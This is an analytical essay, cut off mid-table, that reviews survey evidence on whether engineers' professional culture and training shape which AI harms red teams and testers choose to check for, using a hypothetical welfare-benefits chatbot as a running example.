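# Does the professional culture of engineers shape which AI harms get tested for?

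## The claim, and the steps from an engineer's training to a safety test

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) test their systems for harmful behaviour before release and often afterwards. No test can cover every harm, so someone has to choose which ones to test for. The people who choose usually have a technical education. Several critics argue that, as a result, the tests concentrate on harms that engineers learn to notice, while other harms go untested until they reach the public.

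The claim has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, engineers' training causes them to miss certain harms, so a different education would produce different tests. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) comes close to this. It argues that technical disciplines teach a "view from nowhere", the belief that science finds objective truths without reference to anyone's lived experience, and that AI will go on marginalising the same groups unless the educational system changes. In the weak form, testers' backgrounds affect what they test, wherever those backgrounds came from. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) makes a claim of this sort about red teams, which try to make an AI system misbehave to find its failures. It argues that who sits on the team determines which values and areas of risk get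 priority.

The weak claim can be true while the strong one is false. Suppose that people with little interest in social questions choose to study computing and are still uninterested when they graduate. Their tests would show the pattern even though their training didn't cause it. Universities can help by teaching differently if training is the cause, but if it isn't, a company does better to put other people on the team.

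Gillespie, Shaw and two colleagues, all at Microsoft Research, warn in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) that AI testing could miss harms in the way social media companies did. Those companies first asked their own engineers and other employees to judge which posts did harm. These employees easily recognised some kinds of harm but missed others, and the companies often underestimated what women, ethnic minorities and people with stigmatised sexual identities faced on their services. The essay draws on earlier research into content moderation and contains no new study of AI testers, so it gives a reason to look for the same pattern in AI testing but doesn't show that it exists there.

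### Three beliefs about what engineering is

Professional culture means the beliefs that members of an occupation share about what their work is, what counts as skill and what lies outside the job. In *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?*, the sociologist Erin Cech attributes three such beliefs to engineering. The technical/social split is the belief that technical and social tasks are separate and that the social ones matter less. An engineer who holds it can agree that a form confuses people and still think that fixing it is somebody else's job. Depoliticisation is the belief that engineers can and should keep cultural and social concerns out of "real" engineering work. The meritocratic belief is that people succeed through talent, training and effort, and fail because they lack them.

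Cech (2013), in *The (Mis)Framing of Social Justice*, describes how the last two make each other harder to challenge. An engineer who raises a question about inequality is seen as bringing politics into a technical meeting. If colleagues consider the question anyway, they can answer that the system rewards merit, so it is fair and unequal results need no repair. The chapter is a theoretical argument about social justice in engineering classrooms, which Cech supports with quotations from students and earlier research. It does not discuss AI.

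According to Cech's chapter, the culture can persist even if engineers don't hold these beliefs, as long as they go along with it. Cech thinks the pressure to do so is considerable, because colleagues may ignore or punish those who don't. A survey used to test the idea could therefore find that a team's engineers care about the poor, even though their tests leave the poor out.

Engineering's official codes of ethics, however, tell engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health and welfare of the public", and to notify the proper authority if someone overrules their judgement and endangers the public. Cech asked whether an engineering degree strengthens students' attachment to this public welfare responsibility, and *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* reports that their attachment weakened.

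### Most AI teams come from computing

It is unclear how far this applies to AI, because few AI practitioners (people who build, test or manage AI systems for a living, whatever their degree) are engineers in the sense of Cech's codes and licences. *AI Pathways* (Magrini and Milde, 2025), an analysis for the labour-data firm Lightcast, found that 80% of AI workers in technology roles had studied computer science or another science, engineering or mathematics subject. Only 11% of AI engineers' qualifications focused on AI. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimated that about 519,000 people in the United States develop AI systems. Data scientists, data engineers, software developers and machine-learning engineers account for nearly 45% of the job advertisements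 for such work since 2010.

Hardly any software developers hold an engineering licence. NCEES, the council that runs the American licensing exams, introduced a software engineering exam in 2013 and dropped it after April 2019. It drew 81 candidates in five sittings. Candidates first had to pass a general engineering exam, and according to IEEE-USA InSight, many competent software engineers have backgrounds that do not prepare them for it.

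A finding about students of mechanical or civil engineering carries over to AI teams only if computing degrees teach something similar. James Malazita's work in science and technology studies gives some support for this. Malazita argues that computer science uses abstraction (stripping a problem down until a program can handle it) in ways that keep politics out of shared work. Malazita describes an introductory programming course that taught computing through feminist and critical race theory, and reports that the curriculum, the classroom culture and the practice of coding itself all made this difficult. Because this was a single course, it doesn't show how common such difficulties are.

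### From a degree to a list of failures

The full argument has six stages: education, personal values, team priorities, threat model, tests run and failures found. With this many stages, even strong links can produce a small overall effect. Suppose that each stage influenced only the next, and that a shift of one standard deviation at any stage moved the next by half a standard deviation, which would be a large effect in social research. A shift of one standard deviation in education would then move failures found by 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 0.03 standard deviations. A striking result about students' values is therefore, on its own, weak evidence about what a safety test will catch.

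Engineering culture can also influence testing without passing through every stage. People who merely go along with the culture pass it on even if they don't share its values. Tools can pass it on too. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022) found that most of the AI ethics toolkits it examined detached ethics from its setting and favoured technical fixes over social and political considerations. A team that adopts such a toolkit takes on its assumptions, whatever the team members studied.

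To illustrate the stages, this section uses a hypothetical case in which a state welfare agency hires a company to build a chatbot that answers questions about benefits in English and Spanish. A malicious user could get the chatbot to give instructions for making a weapon. The chatbot could also tell a claimant who asks in Spanish that she has sixty days to appeal a decision when she has only thirty, and she could lose her benefit as a result. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that AI safety research should cover both catastrophic and social harms, which would make the same team responsible for both failures.

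During an engineer's education, no one has yet listed either harm for testing. A computing student learns to see a way past a security control as a fault in the program, and she may also learn to see a misleading answer from a welfare office as a fault. She has her own views about poverty and public duty, which the degree may change.

The first real decision comes when the team sets its priorities. Weapon instructions easily make the list, because the company forbids them in all its products and a newspaper would report them. The deadline tends to be dropped from the safety plan at this point, when someone files it under accuracy, customer support or the agency's responsibility. The technical/social split could explain this gap in the tests, but the gap does not by itself prove a blind spot. It could also reflect a sensible division of labour, provided that somebody else does check the deadlines.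 And a team that sees both harms clearly may still be right to test for weapon instructions first, because they could kill many people, while a wrong deadline hurts one household at a time.

Next the team writes a threat model, which lists the harms, attackers and settings that a test assumes. It often starts from a harm taxonomy, a scheme for sorting harms into categories. *Organization Matters* (2025) describes how taxonomies and threat models guide which harms red teamers look for and which groups of users they consider. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) identifies a source of blind spots at about this stage, when companies' predictions about how their models will affect the world shape who joins the red team and which scenarios it tries.

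The weapon request fits a threat model well because it involves an attacker. Red teaming began with military exercises in which soldiers played the enemy, then spread to computer security. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) argue that AI red teamers still mostly picture a threat as someone trying to break the system. The Spanish-speaking claimant isn't trying to break anything. Unless a team member adds an honest user with an ordinary question to the list, the deadline gets left out at this stage, even if it was included in the previous one.

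The next step is testing. Besides red teaming, companies run benchmarks, which score different models on the same fixed set of test items. Public test material already exists for requests about violence. HarmBench, one of the collections that Alvarado Garcia and colleagues compare, holds about 2,400 test cases under a standard taxonomy that includes violence, hate and self-harm. To test for errors about the deadline, someone has to write questions in Spanish, get the correct rules from the agency and keep them up to date. Someone also has to test the chatbot together with the agency's website. CSET points out that most red-teaming exercises examine a model in isolation. If the chatbot takes its wrong answer from an outdated page on the website, the model will pass every test that leaves the website out.

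The last stage is the record of failures. A rater reads the chatbot's replies and judges whether they are harmful. A policy rater, who is trained in the company's written rules, may well pass a fluent, polite reply that gives the wrong number of days for a deadline. Suppose the red team makes 1,000 attempts to get weapon instructions and succeeds four times. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the unwanted output, is 0.4%. If all four successes came from asking the chatbot to play a character in a story, the team has found one failure mode, or distinct way the system goes wrong. The record contains no wrong deadlines because nobody asked about deadlines.

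A low attack success rate can therefore coexist with poor coverage, which is the share of the harms a system can cause that a set of tests looks for. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) treats coverage as the main aim of red teaming, describing it as a comprehensive view of a model's "harm surface". In the invented case, the tests look for one of two harms, so coverage is half. For a real system, nobody knows the full list of harms, and a team that estimates coverage from its own taxonomy has no independent check on the result. An outside list helps. One candidate is an incident database, a public collection of reported cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, though it also has its own categories and gaps.

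### Other explanations for the same gap

Suppose the company tests for weapon instructions but never for Spanish deadlines. Professional culture would explain this, but so would at least five other things.

Engineers may share certain values because people who hold them enter the field and stay in it (selection), or because training changes people (socialisation). Cech concedes in a footnote to the 2013 chapter that students who already believe in meritocracy may be more likely to choose science and engineering. In remarks on a University of Maryland, Baltimore County page, Cech also allows that young adults may simply grow more cynical. Researchers can separate these possibilities by questioning the same engineering students at entry and at graduation, and doing the same with students of other subjects. If trainee nurses and historians lose interest in public welfare at the same rate as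 engineering students, the engineering curriculum is not the cause.

Employers' incentives may influence which AI harms get tested for more than engineers' education does. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of AI practitioners. More than 120 of them mention that companies give responsible AI, meaning work on matters such as fairness, privacy and safety, lower priority than the rest of AI development. Gillespie and colleagues add that a company's own red teamers may have little linguistic, legal or cultural training and that nothing in their jobs rewards it. To separate the effects of education and incentives, researchers could compare people with different training inside one company, or compare the tests that the same engineers write before and after they move to an employer with different aims.

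Law has a similar influence. Deng and colleagues found four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities, and privacy came first in all of them, which the reviewers connect with existing privacy regulation. Comparing similarly trained teams under different laws would help separate the effect of law from that of training, as would a record of one team's tests before and after a new law. If a legislature began to fine agencies for wrong answers in Spanish and the missing tests appeared a month later, the law would explain why the tests were added, but training might still explain why they had been missing.

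Some harms are easier to measure than others, which could also explain why they get tested for. A program can check thousands of replies for weapon instructions, but checking whether replies give the right deadline requires an answer key that changes with the rules. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that red teaming favours risks that are easy to measure, matter for compliance or have caused public controversy. To test the measurement explanation, a researcher could give the same team a finished answer key and see whether it starts testing deadlines. This explanation is hard to separate completely from professional culture, because a profession's idea of skill includes an idea of what counts as a proper measurement.

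The remaining alternative explanation is language, which also differs between the two harms in the invented case. Most red-teaming datasets rely on English prompts, as Alvarado Garcia and colleagues note, so a team may miss the Spanish deadline only because no one on it reads Spanish. Checking whether the team tests both harms in both languages would help separate the explanations. Language is the problem if the team tests deadlines in English but not in Spanish. If it tests weapon requests in both languages but deadlines in neither, it is overlooking a kind of harm.

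Few existing studies can make comparisons of this sort. Of the 161 that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews can show how practitioners explain their choices, but practitioners may not know which of these forces influenced them. To check the weak claim, a researcher could ask people with different training to test the same system, with the same instructions, pay and tools, and count the kinds of harm each group tries to find. The strong claim would be much harder to check, because a university would have to randomly assign students to different versions of a degree, and someone would have to read the test plans those students wrote years later at work.

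## Surveys of engineering students and working engineers

The first step in the argument is that engineering education affects students' personal values. The best-known evidence for this comes from students who began engineering degrees in 2003 at four Massachusetts colleges: the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); the University of Massachusetts at Amherst (UMass); Smith, a women's college; and Olin, which teaches only engineering. Cech (2010), in *Trained to Disengage?*, compared the answers that 245 of these students gave to web surveys in different years of their degrees.

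Cech calculated a score for public engagement from three questions about how much different things matter to a successful career, which students rated from 1 (very unimportant) to 5 (very important) in their first and third years. A score for social consciousness combines four other questions about how much different things matter to the student personally, which students rated from 1 to 4 in their first and fourth years.

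| Question | First year | Later year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Importance to a successful career (1 to 5)** | | | |
| Professional and ethical responsibilities | 4.31 | 4.19 | −0.12 |
| Understanding the consequences of technology | 4.39 | 3.94 | −0.45 |
| Understanding how people use machines | 4.28 | 3.55 | −0.73 |
| Public engagement score | 4.35 | 3.89 | −0.46 |
| **Personal importance (1 to 4)** | | | |
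| Improving society | 3.32 | 3.24 | −0.08 |
| Being active in my community | 2.87 | 2.68 | −0.19 |
| Helping promote racial understanding | 2.59 | 2.20 | −0.39 |
| Helping others who are in need | 3.11 | 2.89 | −0.22 |
| Social consciousness score | 2.90 | 2.72 | −0.18 |

Every rating fell, though from a high starting point, and third-year scores for public engagement were still well above the middle of the scale. The steepest fall was in "understanding how people use machines", which is also the item most relevant to the benefits chatbot's wrong deadline. To think of testing for that failure, an engineer has to picture an ordinary person relying on the system.

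The career questions are hard to interpret, however. A student might learn from an internship that employers don't reward an interest in how people use machines, and then rate it lower without caring about it any less. The personal questions avoid this problem and show a smaller fall. The social consciousness score dropped by 6% of its scale's range, compared with nearly 12% for public engagement.

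Cech's 2014 article, *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?*, covered 326 students, more than the 2010 paper, and followed them for longer. MIT students made up 55% of the sample, compared with 36% in the 2010 paper, so the later results depend more on one elite university. Cech said in *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?* (2014), an interview for the magazine of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), that all three career ratings and the social consciousness score had fallen significantly. Graduates who took engineering jobs answered the questions again 18 months after college, and Cech found that their interest in public welfare had not returned. Eighteen months is early in a career, and Cech told NSPE that a sample of this size "can't be the final word".

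### Did the teaching cause the fall?

In the 2010 paper, Cech writes that the programmes' lack of emphasis on ethics is "causally related" to the fall. The abstract of the 2014 article is more cautious, saying that concern "may actually decline" and that the programmes' emphases are "directly related" to students' commitments. A plausible causal mechanism is that engineering courses leave little room for discussing public welfare. In Rice University's press release, *Engineering education may diminish concern for public welfare issues* (2013), Cech gives the example of discussing whether to make a computer faster and more expensive, or simpler and affordable for more customers.

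To measure emphasis, Cech asked the students how important three things were to their programme: ethical and social issues, a broad education, and the policy implications of engineering. In the third year, these had a combined score of 2.82 on a four-point scale, compared with 3.76 for foundations in maths and science. Cech asked students rather than lecturers because a message that never reaches students can't change them. That is reasonable, but it means the same person reports both the supposed cause and the effect. A student who already cares about ethics may remember a lecture on it that a classmate has forgotten, and so rate the programme's emphasis on ethics higher.

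One of Cech's own results may mean that students' values affect how they rate their programme's emphasis on ethics, as well as the other way round. Students who thought this emphasis had weakened between the first and third years tended to have higher social consciousness scores in the fourth. Cech suggests that these students noticed what was missing and resisted. Another possibility is that students who care a lot about society judge their courses most harshly.

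The statistical link is also weak. Cech's models account for 4.4% of the variance in how much students' public engagement changed, and 5.6% for social consciousness. Compared with guessing the average change for every student, using each student's gender, college and opinion of the programme would reduce the typical error by only about 2% for public engagement and 3% for social consciousness. Nearly all the variation between students comes from outside the model, and some of it is noise in their answers. The programme's perceived emphasis did not predict the steepest fall in the survey, which was on how people use machines.

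The curriculum may still have lowered students' concern. If all four programmes lowered every student's concern by the same amount, the average would fall, but the model would still explain none of the variance because it can only account for differences between students. For the same reason, the model can't show that the programmes caused the fall in the average.

Comparing the colleges gives more reason to doubt the causal claim. In the 2014 analysis, students who rated their programme one point higher for its emphasis on ethical and social issues went on to score between 0.26 and 0.35 points higher on Cech's four measures. If that emphasis changes students, colleges that emphasise ethics more should graduate more concerned students. Cech found that the colleges did differ in emphasis but that their students' beliefs hardly differed. This would be expected if the ratings partly depend on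 the student giving them. Four colleges are too few to settle this, and Cech offers another explanation, which is that even unconventional programmes come to resemble the rest because they need accreditors to take them seriously.

Students can also resist a programme's message. Interviews with 26 students at two engineering programmes that focus on public welfare found that students had trouble defending their identity as engineers and justifying the value of non-technical work. The split between the technical and the social seems able to persist in a programme designed to overcome it, perhaps because students meet it everywhere else.

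The largest gap in Cech's evidence is that the 2010 sample contained no students of other subjects, so the survey can't separate an effect of engineering from a change that students of every subject go through. The decline can't be the result of caring students dropping out, because the sample included only people who started in engineering and stayed, and the same people answered both times.

### Other universities, other results

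A decade later, Howland, Jesiek and colleagues (2024) tried to repeat part of the study in *Measures of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students*. They surveyed students who entered Arizona State, Brigham Young, Purdue and the Colorado School of Mines in 2015. The students' social consciousness score, based on four questions very similar to Cech's, was 2.97 at the start and 2.95 in the final year, a change too small to distinguish from zero. In Cech's 2014 article, the score dropped from 2.94 to 2.74.

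The two results differ by more than sampling error easily explains. The gap between the two changes is 0.18 points, with a standard error of 0.08 if all four averages are treated as independent, which probably overstates the uncertainty. Something about the students, the colleges or the period was different. Howland and colleagues mention the 2016 presidential election and the national argument about race, both during their study. Their students came to rate "helping to promote racial understanding" as more important, while in Cech's study its rating fell the furthest of the four personal questions.

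Other measures in the 2015 group were steady or improved slightly. Students' average score on an eight-question test of professional ethics rose from 5.6 to 5.9. By the final survey, more students rejected the idea that an engineer's first duty is to the employer, and more rejected the idea that users are entirely responsible for risky uses of a new technology.

Howland and colleagues tested only part of Cech's finding, and that part did not replicate. They didn't ask what makes a successful career, so their data have no direct counterpart to Cech's steepest declines. Of the 757 student volunteers who answered the first survey, only 226 answered all three, although those who dropped out had started with similar scores.

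Howland and colleagues' most useful result for the question of AI testing may be that, in every survey, students ranked health and safety first among seven considerations in engineering work and social considerations last, behind manufacturability and cost. The researchers caution that "social" was a vague item. Still, a priority that stays low could influence what engineers test as much as one that falls. That would fit the weak form of the claim better than the strong one, since these students ranked social considerations last in their first semester.

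Averages can also hide opposite changes among individual students. Among civil, environmental and mechanical engineering students at five institutions who answered repeated surveys between 2012 and 2014, 57% showed no significant change in their sense of social responsibility, while scores fell for 23% and rose for 20%. The students whose scores fell had started with higher scores. Some of that pattern would occur by chance, because people who score unusually high on one survey tend to score lower on the next.

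Schiff, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported a result between Cech's and Howland's in *Influences and inhibitors in STEM undergraduate social responsibility development*. They surveyed 124 students at the Georgia Institute of Technology shortly before their first semester, in 2017, and again near graduation in 2021. Students' awareness of social problems and their views on the skills a professional needs stayed about the same. Professional connectedness, which measures whether students feel a duty to help others through their work, fell from 5.65 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. This fall may have come late in the degree, because Schiff, Lee and colleagues (2023) had found no overall change among 128 students at the midpoint in 2019, in *The Impact of Community Engagement on Undergraduate Social Responsibility Attitudes*.

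The researchers also asked students to divide ten stones among eight possible career priorities. Between 2017 and 2021, salary came to matter more to these students, gaining an average of 0.39 stones. Helping others gained 0.15, which could be chance.

Schiff and colleagues also asked where students encountered questions of social responsibility. In the final survey, 68% said they explored such questions on their own at least monthly, for example by reading the news, and 59% said they discussed them with friends that often. Only 20% said they encountered such questions at least monthly in courses for their major. If engineering courses change students' values, this suggests they do so mostly by leaving out social responsibility.

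### Who enters engineering and who leaves

Selection can happen at the start, when people choose a subject, or later, when some of them give it up.

In *Defining a Successful Engineering Career*, Frye and Streiner (2026) put Cech's three career questions to 1,675 first-year engineering students in the United States, China and the Netherlands. American students gave the highest ratings and Dutch students the lowest, and country predicted the answers better than anything else the survey measured. The students had just started their degrees, so four years of engineering education can't explain these differences, though people in different countries may also use rating scales differently. Students who had encountered ethics in their technical courses gave higher ratings on all three questions, but those who had taken a general ethics or philosophy course did not. Because the students answered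 only once, we can't tell whether the teaching raised their ratings or whether students who cared more were more likely to remember it.

Angela Bielefeldt, an engineering professor at the University of Colorado Boulder who worked on the five-institution survey, asked whether engineering loses its most socially motivated students. Earlier interviews had suggested that it does. Of ten students who had chosen engineering mainly to help disadvantaged people, seven left within three years, compared with four of the other 24. None of the interviewed students who left gave the lack of chances to help people as their only reason; they also mentioned dull courses, unsupportive staff and internships they disliked.

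Bielefeldt (2017), in *Disengaging or Disappearing?*, then checked this with more students, following four groups of first-years at one university. Roughly the top quarter of each group on a social responsibility scale counted as high scorers. In the group that entered in 2011, 45% of high scorers left engineering, compared with 28% of the others. The figures were 44% and 34% for 2012, and 39% and 34% for 2014. In the 2015 group, which Bielefeldt could follow for only three semesters, high scorers left less often than the others (23% and 28%). None of these differences was statistically significant at the 5% level.

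Across all four groups combined, about 37% of high scorers left, compared with 31% of the others. Even if that gap is real, it would only lower the share of high scorers from 28% of those who started to 26% of those who stayed. A change that small can't explain much of a difference between engineers and other people.

The results are also harder to apply to AI because Bielefeldt counted anyone who moved to a subject outside engineering as having left, and computer science is outside engineering at this university. A socially motivated student who switched from civil engineering to computing would count as a loss to engineering, even though they might now be testing chatbots.

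### Engineers beside students of other subjects

The Georgia Tech study comes closest to providing the comparison with non-engineering students that Cech's lacks, since 41% of its students were not in engineering. Schiff and colleagues found that, among students who entered with the same scores, those in engineering finished about 0.19 points lower on the overall seven-point scale. That is roughly a third of a standard deviation, but with only 124 students the true difference could be close to zero or nearly twice as large. Georgia Tech teaches computer science in a separate college from engineering, so the comparison group probably includes many of the students most likely to build AI.

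A much larger study of political attitudes points to a smaller effect. In *Changing Minds*, Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer (2025) used surveys of about 300,000 students at 477 American colleges, who answered once when they started and again when they graduated. They compared students who started with similar political views and similar plans for what to study, but took different majors. Relative to the natural sciences, the social sciences and humanities moved students about 0.09 standard deviations to the left, while economics and business moved them 0.14 to the right.

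Studying engineering moved students about 0.06 standard deviations to the political right, as did studying health and education. Nursing and teaching are not usually thought to train people to ignore the public, so a shift that engineering shares with those fields is poor evidence of a distinctive engineering culture. Political views are also only a rough measure of concern for public welfare, since a conservative engineer may care a great deal about safety.

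The study supports the general idea that a field of study can change people. Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer tested whether fellow students or expected earnings explained the shifts, found little evidence for either explanation, and concluded that teaching was the main cause. Socialisation is therefore real, but its effect in engineering looks modest. On these estimates, the link from education to values is weaker than the half a standard deviation assumed in the six-stage example.

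### Does ethics training leave a trace at work?

*Learning to prioritize the public good* (2024), by Erin Cech and Cynthia Finelli, uses a survey of a representative sample of practising American engineers to look for lasting effects of ethics training. Engineers who remembered being taught about their public welfare responsibilities in engineering classes understood those responsibilities better than other engineers. They were also more likely to have noticed an ethical issue at work and to have done something about one. Nearly a third of the engineers said they had never had such training anywhere.

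*Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges?* (Goldenkoff and Cech, 2024) describes a survey of more than 500 engineers, in which those with training were 30% more likely to have noticed an ethical issue and 52% more likely to have taken action. These are relative increases, so if 20% of untrained engineers had noticed an issue, for example, the figure for trained engineers would be 26%.

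These answers depend on memory. An engineer who once reported a dangerous fault may remember a relevant lecture that a colleague who never faced such a decision has forgotten. Engineers may also describe their own conduct generously. And students who already cared about the public may have chosen the courses that covered it, in which case values they already held would be mistaken for an effect of the training.

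Training at work, in professional societies or elsewhere in college had comparatively little connection with what engineers noticed or did. This counts against the simplest version of the memory problem, because if conscientious engineers just remembered more training of every kind, those other kinds should have shown a similar connection. Conscientious students may still have picked different classes.

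In a smaller survey, Cech, Finelli and two colleagues asked 120 engineers about an invented situation rather than their past conduct (*Does Public Welfare Responsibility Training in Engineering Education Shape Engineering Professionals' Reasoning about Ethical Issues?*, 2022). They recruited the engineers through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each engineer imagined working on a phone camera that recognises faces and discovering that their boss was falsifying data. The researchers randomly varied what the data were about: toxic materials, whether the camera worked equally well on light and dark skin, compliance with disability law, or sexual harassment in the division.

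Engineers who remembered undergraduate training in ethical responsibilities were less inclined to call the issue irrelevant to their work, by one point on a five-point scale. The difference was 0.86 points for training in public welfare and 0.76 for training in the social consequences of design. The evidence that training makes engineers more willing to report a problem is much weaker. Those with public welfare training were about half a point less inclined to say that reporting would be outside their comfort zone, but this difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The researchers ran twelve such comparisons, and only the first result, on ethics training and relevance, remains significant under the strictest common correction for that number.

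The survey randomised the story but not the training, so it has the same difficulty establishing cause and effect as the larger one. It also relies on engineers' memories of their training. Only 32% recalled undergraduate training in ethical responsibilities, and 19% recalled any in public welfare. On average, they had finished their latest degree about nine years earlier, well after American accreditors began to push engineering programmes to teach ethics. Either many had forgotten their training or they had received very little.

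The randomized part of the study allows one comparison that bears on AI. An engineer who accepts the technical/social split would be expected to find a camera that fails on dark skin less relevant than a toxic one. Cech and Finelli found no significant difference between the two versions, but with about 30 engineers in each group, they could have missed a moderate one. Engineers were more likely to call the issue irrelevant when it concerned sexual harassment, which is further from camera design.

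In every version, however, the engineer learns from the story that something is wrong, and has only to decide whether it matters and whether to report it. Someone who plans tests for an AI system has to think of the failure before anyone has seen it. A person could be excellent at judging and reporting a known problem but poor at anticipating an unknown one.

### Computing students and AI

Most of this evidence concerns engineers who may never work on AI. In the most relevant study, researchers interviewed 62 master's students in electrical and computer engineering at a large public university about the dangers of AI. Most were deeply concerned about AI's ethical and public welfare problems, and most felt unprepared to deal with them at work. They said their courses often left out ethics or treated it as a "soft skill" less important than technical knowledge. Some had learned apathy about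 ethics from their programme, but most wanted more training.

The students seem able to see social harms. But an interviewer who asks about the dangers of AI directs their attention to those dangers, and at a company, nobody might ask that question before a product launch. The students' account fits Cech's idea that people can go along with a culture they don't share.

Computing students at Georgia Tech described a similar gap between their values and their prospects. One told Schiff and colleagues that she had become more cynical about the technology industry and her ability to influence it, and expected to do socially useful work in side projects or as a volunteer. A music technology student said that she constantly had to make a business case for ethics because the company culture was about money. Both students still cared about social questions but had learned something about employers,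 which supports the incentives explanation at least as well as the education one. The researchers also cite their group's earlier finding that computer science undergraduates had lower levels of social responsibility than students overall. That suggests the engineering findings may carry over to computing, but it doesn't show whether the degree reduces social responsibility or attracts students who have less of it.

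These studies record what people say they value, what they remember doing and how they react to a story. None of them measures AI testing, and none of the researchers compared the answers with a test plan or a list of failures. The closest link is an anecdote that Cech told NSPE. A computer science graduate student and his colleagues were building software to help autistic children learn to recognise emotions from faces. Some high school students who toured the lab couldn't get it to work, and one of them said that it didn't work on black people. He was right, and nobody in the lab had thought to test for this. Cech told the story to show why engineers should think about public welfare, but everyone in the lab was white, so the oversight may have had more to do with who worked there than with what they had studied.

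## Surveys comparing AI practitioners' priorities with the public's

An AI team has to decide which harms matter for the system it is building, whatever values its engineers graduated with. Several groups of researchers have asked both AI practitioners and the public what they think is important in an AI system. A difference between their answers would support the weak form of the claim, that testers' backgrounds affect what they test, but it wouldn't show what caused the difference.

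The founding study is an American survey, *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022). It covered a sample of 743 people matched to the US census, 755 crowdworkers (who do small paid jobs online, such as labelling data for AI) and 175 AI practitioners. Removing anyone who failed more than one attention check left 516, 607 and 140 respectively.

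Everyone first picked the five most important of 12 values. They then rated some of the values for particular AI systems, which predicted disease for a clinic, loan repayment for a bank, responses to advertisements, or which films a viewer would enjoy. Finally, they said what developers should do when two values conflict, for example when treating everyone equally makes predictions less accurate.

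### Lower ratings, but more weight on fairness

In the first task, 76% of the public sample picked safety, and more than 60% picked each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners picked safety and performance less often than the public did, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. When fairness conflicted with performance, the public split almost evenly, while practitioners leaned further towards fairness.

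The public cared more than AI practitioners did about performance, which the survey defined as results that are useful, accurate and fast. Critics of engineering culture would probably expect the opposite, since performance is supposed to be what engineers care about.

In the second task, however, practitioners rated most values lower. The table shows how much three characteristics changed the ratings when Jakesch and colleagues controlled for the other characteristics they measured. The scale apparently runs from 0 to 1, so one step on the original five-point scale is 0.25.

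| Value | AI practitioner, compared with the public | Woman, compared with a man | Film recommendations, compared with bank loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | −0.08 | +0.04 | −0.08 |
| Safety | −0.06 | +0.04 | −0.09 |
| Performance | −0.05 | +0.05 | −0.12 |
| Accountability | −0.10 | +0.04 | −0.18 |
| Fairness | −0.06 | +0.05 | −0.18 |
| Transparency | −0.09 | +0.03 | −0.16 |
| Autonomy | about 0 | +0.07 | −0.04 |

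Practitioners and the public differed most on accountability, by less than half a step on the response scale. This is equivalent to two in five practitioners answering "very important" where similar members of the public answered "extremely important". For most values, the kind of system affected the ratings more than who was answering.

Practitioners rated even fairness slightly lower than the public did, although they picked it more often. Both can be true because someone can rate everything a little lower and still put fairness at the top. The order probably affects which harms get tested more than the ratings do, because a team that can run only five tests will choose the five it ranks highest, however strongly it feels about them. Lower ratings overall might instead lead to a smaller budget for testing.

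Under the survey's definitions, the benefits chatbot fails on performance if it gives a wrong appeal deadline, because the answer is inaccurate. If it gets the deadline wrong only in Spanish, it arguably fails on fairness too. A team with the practitioners' priorities might therefore be quicker than the public to check for a gap between the languages, but slower to check for a mistake that affects every claimant. This is a guess, because the survey came before ChatGPT and had no chatbot scenario.

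### What predicted people's priorities

Jakesch and colleagues calculate that differences in political views account for about 27% of the gap between practitioners and the public in how they valued fairness. About 52% of the practitioners described themselves as liberal, compared with 26% of the public sample. Liberals were 10% more likely than conservatives to put fairness among their top five values, and 15.5% more likely to choose it over performance.

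Personal experience of discrimination predicted people's priorities less well. Those who reported discrimination were more likely to choose fairness over privacy, but they weren't more likely to choose fairness over performance and didn't rate it as more important. On this evidence, a company can't assume that testers who have faced discrimination will ask for more fairness tests. They might still notice unfair outputs that others miss, which is a different ability from ranking values.

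Women and Black respondents rated most of the values higher than other people did. The practitioner sample was 40% women and 2.2% Black, compared with 52% and 15% for the public sample. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this difference explains about 15% of practitioners' lower ratings. Only three of the 140 practitioners were Black, which is too few to draw conclusions about what Black practitioners in particular think.

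People who knew more about machine learning did not have different priorities. This result bears most directly on the strong form of the claim, because their priorities should have differed if learning to build AI taught people to discount social values. People familiar with user research, the study of how people use a product, did rate most of the values higher.

This is evidence against an effect of technical training, but not strong evidence. The analysis had already separated practitioners from everyone else, and practitioners tended to know more machine learning, so the difference between the groups could include some effect of training. Jakesch and colleagues recorded people's level of education, but their analysis did not separate computer science graduates from, for example, historians who had taught themselves to program.

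That leaves most of the gap in ratings unexplained. Engineering culture could explain it, but so could income, employers or how the practitioners were recruited. Of the 175 practitioners, 156 answered an open call on Twitter and the other 19 came through mailing lists at a large technology company. People who volunteer on Twitter for a survey about responsible AI may be unusually interested in fairness.

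### Do practitioners put privacy first?

Deng and colleagues found that privacy came first in four surveys, including Jakesch's, but that their results differed on fairness and transparency. The original papers only partly support the finding about privacy.

*AI Ethics* (Khan, Akbar and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 99 people in 20 countries, including lawyers as well as practitioners. *Ethics in the Age of AI* (Pant, Hoda and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 100 AI practitioners, most of them recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) also used Prolific to survey 217 software practitioners, many of whom may not work on AI. The ranks for Jakesch's practitioners come from *Are We Aligned?* (Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed, 2025), which reused the published results.

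| Survey | What people answered | Privacy | Fairness and transparency |
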